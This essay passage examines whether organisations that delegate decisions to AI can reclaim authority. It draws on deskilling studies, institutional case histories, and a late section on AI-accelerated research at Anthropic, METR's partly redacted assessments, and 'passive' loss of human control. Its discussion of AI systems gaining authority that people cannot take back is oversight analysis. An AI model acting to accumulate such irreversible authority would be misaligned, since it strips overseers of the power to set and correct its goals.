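Without moral AI, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, everyone cheats and earns a payoff of 1. When moral AI is available, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose it, because others of their type will cooperate with someone who visibly cannot cheat. Both types then earn more on average, but selfish people earn about 2.1 and conditional cooperators only about 1.3, because selfish people can cheat anyone who uses the moral AI.

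Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The conditional cooperators therefore dwindle, and demand for moral AI falls with them, reaching zero when they make up a sixth of the population. Everyone then cheats again and earns 1.

The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that both types use moral AI, turn away anyone who doesn't, and get 3 each. In others, the erosion continues.

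The conclusions of this formal model follow from its assumptions, but those assumptions suit some settings better than others. They fit quite well for a company whose agents bargain with strangers online. They fit less well for a health authority, which deals with the same hospitals for years, and a ministry could require every authority to use systems that will not leave dialysis patients without treatment. Time in the model has no units, so the erosion could take five years or two centuries.

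### Why authority is hard to take back

Suppose the board wants to choose the region's aims again in year ten. It has the legal power to do so, but several things could stop it from using that power well.

The first is lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed, but the drop is large.

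Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that they could still fly by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map. By analogy, board members might still know how to run a meeting after ten years but struggle to compare one health aim with another, though nobody has measured that kind of loss.

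Institutions also lose records of their reasons. When the United States began refurbishing some nuclear warheads in the 2000s, the agency in charge no longer knew how to make one of their materials, Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers later found that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had never recognised. A health board could lose knowledge in a similar way, since members who kept the dialysis unit open for 20 years may have known what the road was like in January but never written it down.

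AI systems can keep much better records than the warhead agency did. But in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify it. Heilbrunn argues that organisations are becoming more auditable and less accountable. The essay uses invented examples rather than measurements, so it gives a reason to look for this trend but doesn't establish it.

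Dependence can keep a system in place after its flaws are known. In 2019 an English judge found that early versions of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, had not been remotely robust. The Post Office had used Horizon data to prosecute hundreds of branch managers for losses that software errors could have caused. It still ran its branches on Horizon in 2025 because it had not managed to build a replacement.

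The evidence on speed and competition is strongest in finance. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured how long traders could profit from a price difference between two closely related investments. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. No person can react that fast, so firms that wanted to make these trades had to let machines decide. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to stop it made the losses worse by removing new code from the servers that were working correctly.

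A health authority faces much less of this pressure. It has no rival that could take its patients in a fraction of a second, and closing a unit takes months. The volume of decisions is a bigger problem. At 300 budget changes a week, the system would make about 78,000 in five years, many of which would depend on earlier ones. A new board could easily cancel the most recent change, but it might not be able to work out what the budget would have looked like under a different aim.

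### The case that institutions will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and governments adopt new technology even more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can use audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs to control AI without approving every action. They expect a growing share of human work to be specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them, so people would still set the goals.

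Adoption since then has been fast in software and slower elsewhere, which mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption gives institutions time to learn, but a single contract could still take a health authority straight to level C. Robodebt did its damage with simple arithmetic, so officials can lose control of a technology's purpose even when the technology is neither new nor powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger as a prediction about what most institutions will do than as a reassurance about those that delegate carelessly.

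In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only processes that reinforce each other, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose whether to walk through. Closing the dialysis unit could provoke a nurses' strike, a protest or a new political party, any of which might end the delegation. Jedlička describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic and does not promise a good outcome. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval.

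Institutions sometimes take authority back. In February 2015 the British government handed the companies that supervised many offenders in England and Wales to mainly private owners, and it returned the work to the public sector in 2021. The companies employed probation officers, and thousands of staff moved back with the work. An AI system would leave no such staff to transfer, so a health authority that wanted to be able to take planning back from one would have to keep some planners' skills current, perhaps by having them draw up a full budget without the system every year.

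Delegation can also strengthen a weak institution. DeLong (2024), reviewing Davies's book, notes that the vast organisations people find hard to understand or adjust have also made them very rich. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) tested a modest kind of automation in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where officials often stole welfare money. In an experiment covering 19 million people, the state introduced payments that relied on fingerprint checks. Payments became faster and more predictable, less money went missing, and most recipients preferred the new system.

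A later experiment by the same researchers in Jharkhand, another Indian state, had a worse result. Fingerprint checks for subsidised food did not reduce theft by themselves, and they cut benefits by about 10 per cent for people who had not previously registered an ID. Both schemes were at level A, since officials had already decided who should get what. They suggest that automation can give a weak institution more control over its staff, but they are not evidence that such an institution should let a machine choose its aims. A health authority without planners would lose no planning skill by delegating, but it would also be the least able to notice that its system had chosen badly.

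### AI research as a current case

Companies that build AI are among the first to use it for their own long and difficult work. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which on a simple reading means that Anthropic would have been working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Estimates of the overall pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the tests were analysed, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

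Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation by AI must be a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

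None of this shows who sets the research goals. METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, for which somebody has already decided what counts as success. Two laboratories might both double their pace. In one, researchers choose every project and AI systems write the code. In the other, AI systems also propose the projects, and managers approve nearly all of them without time to think of alternatives. The second laboratory would have handed over much of its real authority, but its speed-up would look the same as the first's.

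Telling them apart would require different measurements, such as how many projects AI systems proposed, how often managers rejected those proposals, and whether the managers could explain their choices. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measurements for the wider economy, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Anthropic has urged caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back, and a research programme that only AI systems could understand might come close to giving them such power.

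Competition may limit people's choice of goals even if no AI system chooses them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that it would lose to its rivals unless it automated AI research, and was not willing to slow down alone. If this is right, Anthropic's managers choose the company's goal but believe they have little alternative. Companies have legal reasons to describe such risks to investors in strong terms, so the filing is better evidence of how Anthropic sees its position than of how free it is to choose otherwise.

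The assessment also shows how much an outside body can find out. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

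Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but called a doubling plausible in the private version of its account. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR could therefore question Anthropic and publish a judgement, which is a good part of what Bovens means by accountability. But the public has to take much of that judgement on trust.

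On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The speech is evidence that a government takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show who directs research at any company.

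"Control" could also mean the power to stop a system or the power to decide what it is for. The board at level C formally keeps the power to stop the system but has given up the power to decide its purpose. A briefing by the House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight, which could happen even while every off-switch still works. A rule that people must be able to halt an AI research programme would leave open who chose its goals. Requiring developers to disclose which research directions their AI systems proposed, and who approved those directions and why, would address that question more directly.
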